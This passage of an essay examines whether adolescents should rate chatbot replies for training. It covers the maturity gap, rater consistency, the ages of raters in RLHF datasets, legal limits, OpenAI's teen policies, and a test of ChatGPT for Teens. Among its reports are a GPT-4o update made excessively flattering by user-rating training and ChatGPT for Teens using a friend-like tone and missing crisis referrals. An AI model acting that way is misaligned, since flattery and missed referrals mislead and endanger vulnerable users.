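Most of these experiments gave children time and a quiet room, but the girl in the example consults a chatbot after a quarrel, perhaps with another friend reading over her shoulder. Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues (2019) compared the abilities that matter in each situation among 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries, in *Adolescents’ Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity*.

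Cognitive capacity, measured with tests of memory and verbal fluency, rose steeply from age 10 and changed little after 16. Psychosocial maturity, meaning self-restraint in the face of emotion, excitement or risk, rose steadily and reached adult levels only after 18. The researchers call this difference a "maturity gap". *Adolescent Brain Development and Progressive Legal Responsibility in the Latin American Context* describes a similar result from an earlier sample of more than 900 people, in which self-control and concern for the future, especially around peers, kept maturing into the twenties.

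One component of the psychosocial score was delay discounting, the tendency to value a reward less the longer one has to wait for it. Researchers measure it by finding the sum now that a person values as much as a larger sum later. Someone who would take $60 today instead of $100 in a year, but not $59, discounts the later sum by 40%. *Age differences in future orientation and delay discounting* (Steinberg, Graham and colleagues, 2009) examined this tendency alongside how much people think about the future. Adults generally wait for the larger reward more often than children do.

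The evidence for the gap is weaker than its name suggests. In the international sample, age accounted for only about 9% of the variation in psychosocial maturity, so people of the same age differed from each other far more than the average 14-year-old differed from the average 20-year-old. Psychosocial maturity did not vary significantly with age in Jordan or Kenya, and in Colombia it fell after the mid-twenties. The study tested each person only once, so some of the differences between age groups could be due to generation rather than age.

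The measures raise a more basic doubt about dividing decisions into calm and emotional ones. Staff tested each participant alone, at home, at school or somewhere the participant chose. The psychosocial score combined delay discounting, a questionnaire about resisting peers, a card-gambling game and the time people paused before starting a puzzle. None of these tested how adolescents decide when they are angry and with friends. Counting a preference for money now as immaturity also assumes that patience is the right answer, when taking the money can be sensible for someone who is short of it. The results are reasonably good evidence that reasoning ability levels off in the mid-teens, but much less direct evidence about how adolescents decide when they are upset.

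Icenogle and colleagues use the gap to argue for two legal ages. They suggest 16 for decisions without much time pressure, emotion or coercion, and 18 or older for decisions where these are likely to impair judgment. Where the general age of majority is 18, there is often already an exception for consent to medical treatment or research. Their own study needed parental consent for every participant under 18 except in Sweden, where the law does not require it for those over 15.

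A person is usually considered competent to consent if she can understand the relevant information, see how it applies to her, reason about the options and state a choice. Remembering strings of digits is at best an indirect test of these abilities, so the figure of 16 is not enough to decide whether a particular patient is competent. Comparing two chatbot replies also requires less competence than agreeing to an operation, because the rater does not have to foresee years of consequences and can easily change her mind. The minimum age for consent to surgery would therefore be too strict for raters, although the developer would still need valid permission to recruit them.

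A survey that an adolescent takes while calm records only what she wants when she is calm. A developer could also ask her then how she would like a chatbot to treat her when she is furious. Answering takes reasoning she is likely to have by 16, but she may predict badly what she will want when angry, so the developer should compare her answer with what she chooses when she is angry.

### Answers that express no preference

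Adults, the standard against which adolescents are compared, choose less consistently than developers tend to assume. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many raters' answers do not report a preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. These answers are called non-attitudes. In other cases, people construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so their answers change with the wording. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish both kinds of answer from measurement artefacts, such as a misread task, and from genuine preferences, which may be only partly settled.

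The researchers looked for these patterns in two datasets of adult ratings. In PRISM, where people score chatbot replies out of 100, they found 44 cases in which one person gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They judged 25 of these to be non-attitudes, 14 to be constructed preferences, four to be artefacts and one to be a genuine but unsettled view. One rater scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The labels depend on the researchers' view of which exchanges a person could plausibly care about. The proportions do not apply to ratings in general, because the researchers examined only inconsistent answers.

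In PluriHarms, 100 people scored prompts for harmfulness. When two prompts asked for the same thing in different words, 16.7% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater scored a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

These inconsistencies did not cancel out. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The remaining verdicts are not necessarily the correct ones, because part of the link between consistency and higher harm scores may come from the scale itself. Someone who scores nearly everything at 100 has much less room to be inconsistent than someone who uses the whole scale. Filtering may therefore remove people who see degrees of harm along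 with people who aren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model.

### Running the same checks on adolescents

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four consistency checks, all of which a developer could use with the girl and her two replies.

| Check | What the developer does | What a changed answer may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Shows the same pair again a week later | No preference, or a weak one |
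| Wording | Rewrites both replies without changing the advice | A preference constructed on the spot |
| Order | Swaps which reply comes first | Careless reading |
| Related items | Asks about quarrels with a sibling or a teammate | No settled view on the wider issue |

The score for consistency across time, wording and order is the share of repeated questions that get the same answer. The score for related items is the correlation between a person's answers to different questions about the same value. For ratings out of 100, the developer can count two ratings as the same if they are within, say, 15 points of each other.

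In consistency scores, a weak preference can look a lot like guessing. With two options, someone who guesses every time will match her earlier answer half the time, while someone who leans towards B and picks it 75% of the time will match only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Short tests make this worse, because someone guessing on ten repeated pairs has about a 5% chance of matching eight or more. Repeating one pair many times would separate a 75–25 split from an even one, but a 14-year-old would soon get bored or remember her answers. It is more practical to spread the repeats across many adolescents and judge the question before judging any individual.

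Consistency checks also miss differences in interpretation. If adults take "helpful" to mean informative and a 13-year-old takes it to mean kind, both can answer consistently for months while rating different things. To detect this, the developer would have to ask some participants to explain their choices aloud. The developer should take equal care with framing at every age, since Fernandez-Duque and Baird (2019) found in a review that biases seen in adults often appear in school-age children too. An "I don't know" button would also help, because survey answers change markedly when people can say they have no opinion.

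Adolescents and adults should face the same consistency checks and thresholds. Among the adult raters, demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, which is a reason to test people individually instead of excluding a group in advance. This is not evidence of how consistent 13-year-olds would be. But a developer that excludes adolescents for a level of inconsistency it accepts in adults is screening by age rather than consistency.

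### Which questions, and at what ages

By about 11, most children can make concrete choices between a few familiar things nearly as consistently as university students. Many 7-year-olds cannot, although their choices are far from random. Asking pupils which of two replies they would rather receive after a quarrel is closer to asking them to choose a snack than to state a moral principle, so it is reasonable to try short, specific comparisons like this with 11-year-olds and keep the questions that pass the repeat checks.

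Questions about probability are harder, even when the arithmetic is simple. Caliari and colleagues dropped a coin down a pegboard with eight equally likely slots and let children choose which slots would win. Among fifth graders, 65% picked the best option when one strip of winning slots was plainly longer than the others, but only 56% did when they had to combine two strips and notice that some winning slots overlapped. Roughly half of adults make a comparable mistake when choosing which universities to apply to, so an adult's answer can't safely replace a child's. Answers about risk at 13 or 14 are usable if the developer asks several related questions and models the errors.

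For general questions, such as when a chatbot should contradict its user, it is defensible to expect adult-level reasoning from age 16 if people are not rushed. This age is inferred from tests of memory and fluency, and even adults are unreliable on abstract questions about values. Between 12 and 15, age is a poor guide to maturity. *Introducing an adolescent cognitive maturity index* followed 141 young people from ages 11–14 to 14–18 and estimated each one's age from tests of self-control, risky decisions and emotional processing. The estimates correlated with real age at 0.71, leaving about half of the variation unexplained, and boys in advanced puberty scored as less mature than others their age.

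Answers given in anger or under pressure from friends are unreliable at any age. A developer that wants to know what people prefer when angry or pressured has to study them in those moments, adults as much as adolescents.

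## Why minors are missing from rater pools, and which adults decide instead

A developer can run these checks on adolescents only if it has recruited some. Four well-known feedback datasets break down their raters by age, and none lists a rater who was clearly under 18. Minors enter the training data mostly by accident, when they give a false age or use chatbots themselves, and adults write the rules for how chatbots should treat minors.

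### The published ages

Two of the datasets date from 2022 and now matter mainly as history. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT with contractors from Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), Glaese, McAleese and colleagues trained Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that searched the web for evidence. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) covers 1,500 people who rated replies from 21 models, mostly in conversations about values. The newest dataset is Meta's Community Alignment, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues present in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026). It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

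| Dataset | Year | Youngest age band | Share of raters in that band |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 2022 | 18–24 | 26% |
| Sparrow | 2022 | 15–24 | 11% |
| PRISM | 2024 | 18–24 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | 2026 | 18–34 | 42–74%, depending on the country |

Only Sparrow's age table leaves room for minors, because its youngest bracket starts at 15. But Glaese and colleagues recruited only native English speakers in the UK who had at least an undergraduate degree, and their education table lists nobody without one. British students usually finish a first degree at about 21, so a 17-year-old could have taken part only by graduating unusually early or giving false information. The bracket probably starts at 15 because the researchers used ten-year brackets throughout.

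The InstructGPT figures cover only the 19 contractors who answered a voluntary survey, so 26% means five people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (2024) puts the whole team at 40, which leaves about half the ages unknown. The rest are unlikely to include minors, since Upwork requires freelancers to be at least 18. OpenAI also reported that, for legal reasons, it could not hire contractors by demographic criteria, so it asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The same constraint would have made it hard to recruit minors specifically.

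PRISM's youngest band also starts at 18, and a follow-up suggests that young raters may be hard to track over time. *PRISM-X* (2026) has 530 of the original 1,500 participants. It includes 79 people aged 18–24, about 27% of the number in the first study, compared with 49% for those aged 55–64. Some of the young people may have moved up a band in the meantime. But if the rest were harder to bring back, a developer questioning the same adolescents at 14 and again at 17 should expect to lose many of them.

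Community Alignment is the most revealing case, because Zhang and colleagues tried hard to recruit the right mix of ages. They wanted their raters to match the people who use generative AI in each country. Staff helped people over 55 by video call when they struggled with the software, and a second round of recruitment sought more people from groups the first had missed. Teenagers use generative AI too, but the youngest published age band starts at 18, so their absence does not show up as a shortfall. About 130 of the 3,603 raters fall into none of the published bands, nearly half of them in France. They may have declined to give their age, and nothing suggests that they were minors.

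For the same project, the polling company YouGov surveyed 3,000 adults in each of the five countries about replies to 60 everyday prompts. One prompt asked for help talking to "my mom" and another asked how to get a good score on the SAT, the American university entrance exam. Only adults judged what a good answer to either would be.

Public consultations have followed a similar pattern. In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot in a project called Collective Constitutional AI. They designed the sample to represent US adults. In 2025, OpenAI's collective alignment project compared the views of about 1,000 people around the world with the company's own rules for its models. That sample's size and geographical spread do not show whether anyone under 18 was eligible.

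Complete absence is a different problem from under-representation, because statistical weighting cannot repair it. A developer with too few raters from some group, *g*, can give each of them extra weight:

$$w_g = \frac{\text{group's share of users}}{\text{group's share of raters}}$$

Developers can correct for an underrepresented age group by giving its answers a weight equal to its share of users divided by its share of raters. If people over 55 make up 12% of users and 6% of raters (the numbers are invented), each of their answers counts double. No such weight can be calculated for minors if they make up 10% of users and none of the raters, because the formula would divide by zero. The developer would have to extrapolate from young adults, and age bands as wide as 18–34 are of little use for that. Even narrow bands could mislead, because some traits and values change direction between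 adolescence and adulthood.

### Why recruitment stops at 18

No general law forbids a developer from asking a 15-year-old which of two replies she prefers, but several rules make it slower or riskier. Setting a minimum age of 18 avoids most of these problems.

Developers usually find raters through an intermediary, which sets an age limit. Prolific, where many academic researchers recruit participants, and Upwork both require people to be at least 18, so a developer that uses these sites excludes minors without deciding to. The sites have a reason to be cautious, because in common-law countries a minor can usually back out of a contract that would bind an adult. This makes a 16-year-old freelancer riskier to contract with, especially if the contract transfers rights in what she writes.

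Labour law would probably allow some minors to work as raters. US federal law lets 14- and 15-year-olds do office work for limited hours. From 16, it sets no limit on hours and bars only hazardous jobs. The International Labour Organization's Minimum Age Convention sets a general minimum of 15, with 18 for work likely to harm a young person's health, safety or morals. A 16-year-old could therefore probably compare replies about homework legally in many places, but a job reading violent or sexual text would be much harder to defend.

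Data law mostly affects younger adolescents. In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires services to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information if they are aimed at children under 13 or know that a user is under 13. When the Federal Trade Commission revised the COPPA rule in 2025, it said that passing a child's data to another company to train AI requires separate consent. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets an age limit for online services that rely on consent as their legal basis for using a child's data. Children can give this consent themselves at 16, though each country can lower the age to 13. A survey of 14-year-olds across Europe may therefore need parents' consent in some countries but not others.

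Research ethics rules usually require a parent's permission and the child's own agreement. US federal regulations require both for most government-funded studies of minors, although a review board can sometimes waive the parent's permission. Requiring permission also affects who takes part, since children who hide their chatbot use from their parents are unlikely to ask them to sign a form about it. Commercial labelling often falls outside these rules because it does not count as research. Some companies use ethical review anyway. For example, an independent committee reviewed the design of the Sparrow study.

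The best reason to keep minors out of some rating work is that raters may have to read harmful language. In one Sparrow task, participants tried to provoke the chatbot into breaking a rule, for example by making threats. In another, they read conversations and judged whether the chatbot had broken one. Glaese and colleagues surveyed participants afterwards, and in 12 of 533 surveys about the first task (2.3%), participants reported that it had affected their well-being more than similar work without harmful language. For the second task, the figure was 13 of 209 (6.2%). In an earlier study of toxic language that the researchers cite, it was 62.3%, so the risk varies greatly with the task.

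Letting people skip upsetting material only partly solves the problem, because raters in the reading task saw a conversation before deciding whether to judge it. One rater noted that a conversation about suicide was a sensitive subject. The raters were adult graduates, so their low rates of distress do not show that 14-year-olds would cope equally well.

This reason does not apply to every comparison. When Zhang and colleagues had a model write prompts for Community Alignment, they told it to avoid mental and physical health, abuse, hate speech and politics. An adolescent could safely rate replies to many of the remaining prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with a schedule. But this filter also removes subjects on which adolescents may differ most from adults. Some of those subjects would return if participants wrote their own prompts. They did this in the later stages of the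 project, when the instructions encouraged them to raise matters such as religion, family and relationships.

These rules make recruiting minors more expensive, but they don't justify excluding minors from all rating work. A developer that wants adolescents' views on tone or homework help can get parental permission, screen the prompts and pay for extra supervision, as researchers who study adolescents already do. Setting a minimum age of 18 is cheaper, and no developer has to defend it because nearly everyone in the industry does the same.

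### Minors in the training data anyway

Age limits keep minors out only if platforms enforce them. In *Underage Workers Are Training AI* (2023), Niamh Rowe reported for *WIRED* on teenagers who had joined data-labelling platforms. One, in Pakistan, had started at 15. Some had passed the age checks by using a relative's details, and some had come across disturbing material.

Minors in such cases bear the risks of the work without having their values represented. The platform records the worker as an adult, so the developer cannot compare her answers with those of other age groups. She also has a reason to hide any sign of her age, including opinions that a supervisor might find childish. Much data labelling, such as outlining objects in pictures, doesn't involve her values at all. A few undetected minors would hardly change a pool's average, but because of them, a table of rater ages that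 starts at 18 is not proof that every rater was an adult.

Adolescents leave far more traces in training data by using chatbots themselves. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, 67% of Americans aged 9 to 17 have used an AI chatbot, and 40% of the whole age group named ChatGPT, far more than any other consumer chatbot. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, a US organisation that advises families on technology. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) reports that in a single week, nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity.

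The first figure counts anyone who has ever tried a chatbot, including children below ChatGPT's minimum age of 13. OpenAI's categories are so broad that one question about a bus timetable could count, and a teenager who asks about algebra may later ask about a break-up. Neither figure gives minors' share of all users, which a developer would need to recruit them in proportion. But both show that chatbot use is common at this age, so an adults-only pool leaves out a large group of users.

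Those users can contribute to training by asking questions. In the InstructGPT project, 26,584 of the 33,207 prompts used to train the reward model (80%) came from customers, and contractors wrote the rest. OpenAI warned customers that it might use their prompts this way and filtered out personal details. OpenAI did not report the ages of the people who typed the prompts, and in 2022 most of them were probably adults. One of the sample prompts in the InstructGPT paper is a request for a high school essay. Whoever wrote the prompt, an adult contractor chose between the replies, as in the example of the 14-year-old and her friend.

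Users can also judge replies by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. *Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* describes these users as a more diverse group than the original contractors, since by January 2024 ChatGPT users in 193 countries could give feedback. ChatGPT accepts users from the age of 13, so some of these clicks come from adolescents. User ratings can influence a model. In May 2025, after withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, OpenAI explained that a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had helped to make the update excessively flattering.

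This feedback represents adolescents poorly, though. It comes only from people who click, and a click shows that someone liked a reply without showing what she would have preferred. Parents can also use OpenAI's parental controls to keep a linked teenager's chats out of training, so the most closely supervised teenagers may contribute least.

The developer would also have to know the ages of the users who clicked. OpenAI has a model that predicts users' ages, which it could in principle use to compare adolescents' feedback with adults'. But a 14-year-old who registered as an adult would count as one until the model identified her as a minor, and an adult the model mislabeled would count as a teenager. Even a small error rate could matter. Suppose that 5% of users are minors and that the model correctly labels 90% of both minors and adults (again, the numbers are invented). Of every 1,000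 users, it would label 45 minors and 95 adults as minors, so about two-thirds of the "adolescent" feedback would come from adults. Mislabeling some adults may be acceptable when the goal is to apply safeguards widely, but it would distort an estimate of what adolescents want.

### Who decides instead

Designers tell the contractors who compare replies what to value, so the contractors have less freedom than the word "preference" suggests. When OpenAI collected training data for InstructGPT, it told contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truth and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truth and harmlessness first. It told them to decide borderline cases by asking which output they would rather receive from an assistant helping them with the task. An adult who follows this instruction when judging replies to a teenager's question imagines being helped as an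 adult.

Community Alignment's instructions gave raters even less room to answer for someone else. Raters had to rely "solely" on their own opinions and ignore what the company or other people might value. That makes sense if the aim is to measure raters' own preferences, but it means we shouldn't read an adult's choice in this dataset as a guess at what a 14-year-old would want.

Whoever produces the replies also limits what raters can express. Zhang and colleagues found that only 15% of sets of four replies generated in the usual way included one with traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority. When they asked the model for four replies representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. So even if a developer recruited people who preferred such replies, the usual method would hide that preference. Younger children tend to favour tradition, so a developer that began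 asking them to rate replies could run into this problem immediately.

For teenagers, companies have added written policies to the judgments of general raters. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced the Under-18 Principles, which are part of the document that sets out how the company's models should behave. Under these principles, ChatGPT should put the safety of users aged 13 to 17 first even when this conflicts with other goals, encourage them to seek support offline, treat them "like teens", and be open about what they can expect. It should also take extra care with subjects such as self-harm, romantic role-play, body image and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret.

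OpenAI showed the principles in advance to outside experts, including the American Psychological Association (APA), which reviewed an early draft. The company also has an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, set up in October 2025, and a network of physicians who help it evaluate how its models respond to distress. OpenAI does not mention consulting teenagers in its announcement.

OpenAI then built the principles into a product. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a version of ChatGPT that switches on when users give an age between 13 and 17 or OpenAI's system estimates that they are under 18. Its Study Mode guides students through a problem instead of giving them the answer, and Study Hours turns Study Mode on by default at scheduled times. It also reminds users to take breaks and alerts parents with linked accounts in some high-risk situations. OpenAI credits teachers, scientists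 and education specialists with helping to build Study Mode. The announcement presents teenagers as successful users, including a group who developed a system for finding earthquake survivors with Wi-Fi signals, but does not describe any teenager helping to design the product.

According to other statements, OpenAI has asked teenagers for their views. In July 2026, the company wrote that it works closely with teenagers, parents, educators and others. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that in October the company told the news site Axios it had consulted education experts and teenagers about Study Hours.

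| Decision or policy | Consultation that OpenAI disclosed | Teenagers named as consulted |
|---|---|---|
| Under-18 Principles, December 2025 | APA and other outside experts | No |
| General approach to teenagers, July 2026 | Teenagers, parents, educators, clinicians, governments and others | Yes |
| Study Mode, as described in August 2026 | Teachers, scientists and education specialists | No |
| Study Hours, as described in October 2026 | Education experts and teenagers | Yes |

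When OpenAI mentions teenagers, it doesn't report how many it consulted, how old they were, how it found them, what it asked them or what it changed as a result. Its statements could describe anything from a conversation with five student ambassadors at a launch event to a survey of 5,000 randomly chosen 13- to 17-year-olds. Community Alignment documents its adult raters much more fully. Zhang and colleagues published the raters' ages, instructions and pay, along with their answers.

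Experts are the right people to answer some questions about young people's interests. A psychologist who has treated eating disorders knows more than most 14-year-olds about which chatbot replies could make such a disorder worse, and we don't need to poll teenagers to decide that a chatbot should not explain how to self-harm. Adults without special expertise can also notice dangers to minors. While testing the chatbot Sparrow, Glaese and colleagues found a conversation in which it failed to warn a user who seemed to be the target of grooming.

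Other parts of the policy depend on how teenagers experience a reply. OpenAI promises not to condescend to them, and they are the best judges of whether it succeeds. Rules about secrecy depend on both clinical risk and teenagers' experience. OpenAI's plan for Japan commits it to ensuring that ChatGPT does not help minors hide risky behaviour or health concerns from trusted parents or caregivers. OpenAI names clinicians, researchers, educators and child safety experts as its partners in improving features there. Clinicians can estimate how dangerous it is for a teenager to hide an illness. They may know less about which adults she trusts, or whether she would stop confiding in the chatbot if she expected it to push her towards her parents.

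The answers matter beyond ChatGPT, because OpenAI has also released teen safety policies for outside developers to use in their products. A smaller company can adopt them without consulting psychologists or teenagers itself. That is probably better than having no policy, but any mistake in the policies about what teenagers need also spreads to the products that use them.

Some developers have excluded minors from the product as well as from the rater pool. Anthropic's terms have restricted Claude to adults, and Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters, stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025. If these limits work, they remove most of the need to represent adolescents as users. Otherwise, the company is serving teenagers whose preferences it has neither measured nor planned for.

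### Common Sense Media's test of ChatGPT for Teens

A well-designed policy can still fail in practice. In July and early August 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT with accounts registered to 13- to 17-year-olds. After ChatGPT for Teens launched on 18 August, the institute repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts, for a total of more than 4,000 prompts. On 7 October it published its rating, "Unacceptable Risk", and called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safe for them.

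Some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual role-play. But ChatGPT failed to refer users to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where testers thought it should have. It fell below the institute's 95% threshold on three of the five harms the institute considers most severe. It still talked like a friend when users treated it as a person, although OpenAI's rules for under-18s are meant to prevent this. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, without triggering an alert to the parent.

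OpenAI disputes the results. In AsiaOne's *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), the company argues that most testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active. It told Fried that linking a parent's account to a teenager's can take several hours. The institute received alerts on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics, and concluded that alerts depend more on a user's history than on how serious a message is. OpenAI's explanation fits this result equally well, because those accounts would have finished linking long before. The institute could tell the two explanations apart by linking new accounts, waiting two days and then sending a message about suicide.

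The delay in linking could explain the missing alerts, but it doesn't obviously explain the missed crisis referrals or the friend-like tone. OpenAI replied that, in its own larger-scale data, ChatGPT displayed more hotline resources to under-18s during the period. ChatGPT could do that and still miss a quarter of the cases that need a referral. But the institute's figure depends on the testers' opinion of when a referral was warranted, so a stricter or looser standard would change it.

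The two sides also disagree about age prediction. Testers told ChatGPT they were 13 while using accounts registered to adults, and none of the accounts switched to the teen version over "many days". OpenAI responded that it deliberately looks for several signals before deciding, which can take up to two weeks, and applies some extra protections in the meantime. If the test lasted less than two weeks, the result fits OpenAI's description. But a 13-year-old could still spend up to two weeks with weaker protections than the company thinks she should have.

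Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates. The institute says it has full editorial independence, and a rating this harsh is hard to explain as a favour to a funder.

OpenAI and the institute disagree about whose wishes Study Hours should serve. Parents can set the hours, but a teenager can leave Study Mode during them by deleting a short tag from the message box. The institute, a child-safety group, counts this as a failure of parental control. OpenAI told Fried that the exit is intentional, and that it chose a flexible design over a hard lock after consulting education experts and teenagers. If teenagers did influence that choice, it is the clearest known case of OpenAI acting on their preferences. The institute may still be right that a hard lock would be better for students' learning. OpenAI could strengthen its case by publishing what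 the teenagers said, and whether students who could leave Study Mode learned less than those who could not.

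## Asking adolescents directly

OpenAI says it consulted teenagers about Study Hours, but it has not published the questions. Psychologists have more experience asking young people about their values, and some of their methods work from about the age of five. Researchers have only recently begun to ask adolescents which chatbot replies they want, and the most direct study covers a single conversation.

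### From picture stickers to paired replies

A 7-year-old may not understand the word "conformity" but can recognise a picture of somebody following a rule. The Picture-Based Value Survey for Children has 20 captioned pictures, two for each of Schwartz's ten values, each showing a gender-neutral character acting on the value. In *The Motivational Aspect of Children's Delayed Gratification*, an experimenter asked 205 seven-year-olds from an Israeli twin study how they would like to be in their future lives, and showed them the pictures as removable stickers. Children sort the stickers into five levels, from "very important" to "not at all important". Scholz-Kuhn and colleagues describe this as a forced choice, because the child has to rank the pictures and can't rate them all very important. The researcher then averages the scores of the two pictures for each value.

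Some of the samples that Daniel and colleagues combined used the Animated Values Instrument instead. It consists of 21 short video clips, so the child doesn't need to read. She watches five clips at a time and picks the one most like her and the one least like her. Over 21 rounds, each clip appears five times and meets every other clip exactly once. Its score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{times chosen as most like her} - \text{times chosen as least like her}}{5}$$

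A clip that she picks as most like her three times and least like her once scores 0.4. This method, called best-worst scaling, is efficient because picking the clips most and least like her from a set of five takes two choices and settles seven of the ten pairs in the set. At that rate, 42 choices settle 147 of the 210 possible pairs, while showing her every pair separately would take 210 choices.

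The two instruments' questions also differ, since "How would you like to be?" is about an ideal and "which is most like you?" is about the present. A timid child who wishes she were braver could answer them differently without contradicting herself.

Researchers make people choose between values because people who rate values one at a time tend to call most of them important. Lake and colleagues used best-worst scaling with adults for this reason. But the scores are only relative, so a girl who cares intensely about everything can get the same scores as one who cares about very little.

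With adolescents, Daniel and colleagues mostly used written portraits. Respondents read 40 or 57 short descriptions, each of a person with certain goals, and rate how similar they are to that person. A developer that followed children into their teens and switched from pictures to written portraits would have trouble telling a change in values from a change in method.

General values are also a weak guide to which reply someone wants. A developer who knows that the girl in the earlier example ranks independence above conformity still doesn't know whether she wants the calm advice or the angry message. In a paired comparison, she would choose between the two. In annotation, she would label one item at a time, such as by marking it harmful or harmless. In group deliberation, participants discuss cases before they vote or propose rules. *CALMA* (2025) describes one project of this kind, STELA,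 which derived rules for AI from communities' evaluations of sample dialogues. Participants in a discussion can explain their reasons and raise subjects that the organisers missed. But a popular classmate may sway the group, so it would be sensible to collect private answers before and after.

Annotating a lot can change the annotator. In *IMPACTeen*, Szczęsny, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026) had 25 people label scenes in which someone tries to influence a young person. Each labelled 30 texts at the start and the same 30 again after about 175 others. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) reports that annotators of such texts became faster and more confident, and began to notice that what they had learned had effects outside the work. This training may be good for a 14-year-old annotator, but her last hundred answers would partly reflect it.

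### Consent and assent

Researchers normally need a minor's own agreement, called assent, as well as a parent's consent. This allows her to refuse even if her parent has consented, but it does not usually allow her to take part if her parent has refused.

In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) questioned adolescents online. They recruited parents through CloudResearch Connect, a platform for academic surveys. Each parent consented and received a separate link for their child, who completed an assent form before starting. Recruiting this way is cheap, but nobody can be sure that the child answered, or did so without a parent reading along. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they could not be certain who answered, and suggest verifying the identities of each parent and child in laboratory sessions. A girl who tells a chatbot things she hides from her mother may also not admit it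 with her mother beside her.

An adolescent's assent also means little if she can't change her mind later. For *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!* (2025), Li, Zhang and colleagues asked young people in China to label hurtful messages. They told participants how to delete their own annotations, offered them support from social workers, and required a parent's or guardian's consent for anyone under 18. An AI company could easily take the same precautions.

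Some projects about young people do not ask minors for judgments. *YouthSafe* (2025) collected 344 AI conversations from teenagers, who chose which parts to share, but adult volunteers labelled them. *CAREBench* (2026) had 30 parents compare pairs of chatbot replies, including replies to minors. The five "teenagers" in *IMPACTeen* were 18 or 19 because the researchers had ethical approval only for adults. Szczęsny and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset therefore does not fully capture teenagers' views.

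### Two chatbots and 284 families

Kim and colleagues come closest to giving real adolescents the girl's choice between two replies. In a preregistered study, they recruited 284 parent-child pairs in the United States, with children aged 11 to 15 (average age 13). Of the children, 94% had used an AI chatbot and 58% had used an AI companion app.

Each participant read two conversations, in random order, in which a student tells a chatbot that classmates ignored her ideas for a group project. GPT-4.5 wrote both from the researchers' descriptions, one in 175 words and the other in 179. In the relational version, the chatbot speaks as a friend and tells the student, "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you". In the transparent version, it is still kind but points out that AI doesn't experience feelings and talks about what "many students" feel. Both conversations end with the student planning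 to raise the matter with her group.

After rating each chatbot, participants chose between them.

| Choice | Adolescents | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | 66.8% | 53.4% |
| Transparent | 13.8% | 28.8% |
| Both equally good | 19.4% | 17.8% |

These percentages cover 253 adolescents and 264 parents. They exclude people who were unsure or wanted neither chatbot, and more adolescents (27) than parents (16) wanted neither. About 60% of all enrolled adolescents and 50% of all enrolled parents chose the relational style.

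The difference between the generations is statistically clear but hard to interpret, because Kim and colleagues describe the parents' question in two ways. In their account of the procedure, all participants chose a chatbot for "their own lives". Elsewhere they write that parents chose for their adolescent, and in the questionnaire they reproduce, parents pick one "for your child". If parents saw that wording, the gap does not show that adults and adolescents have different tastes, since a mother might enjoy the friendly chatbot herself and still want the other one for her son.

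The answer options also differed. Parents saw the relational chatbot labelled the friendly "best-friend" and the transparent one the honest "helper", while adolescents saw only "Chatbot A" and "Chatbot B". Few parents would want to reject an honest chatbot for their child, so the labels may account for some of the gap. Repeating the study with the same plain options for both groups, and asking parents both questions, could settle this.

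Adolescents rated the relational chatbot higher for likability, human-likeness, trust and emotional closeness. The gap was largest for closeness, at 3.62 against 2.83 on a five-point scale. The figures cast doubt on Kim and colleagues' conclusion that the two styles seemed about equally helpful. Average helpfulness was 4.29 for the relational chatbot and 3.88 for the transparent one, a wider gap than for trust (3.95 and 3.64). The helpfulness gap was not significant in a model that adjusted for characteristics such as age, but it would be significant in a paired test on the published averages and spreads, however the two ratings were correlated. Some adolescents may have expected better help from the friendlier chatbot.

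Participants also only read transcripts of other people's conversations, rather than receiving the replies after writing about a bad day of their own. A promise to always be there may appeal on first reading and become tiresome after a month, or it may become harder to give up. First impressions are useful for choosing a default style, but not for predicting what adolescents will want after months of use.

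### A need or a reason for doubt

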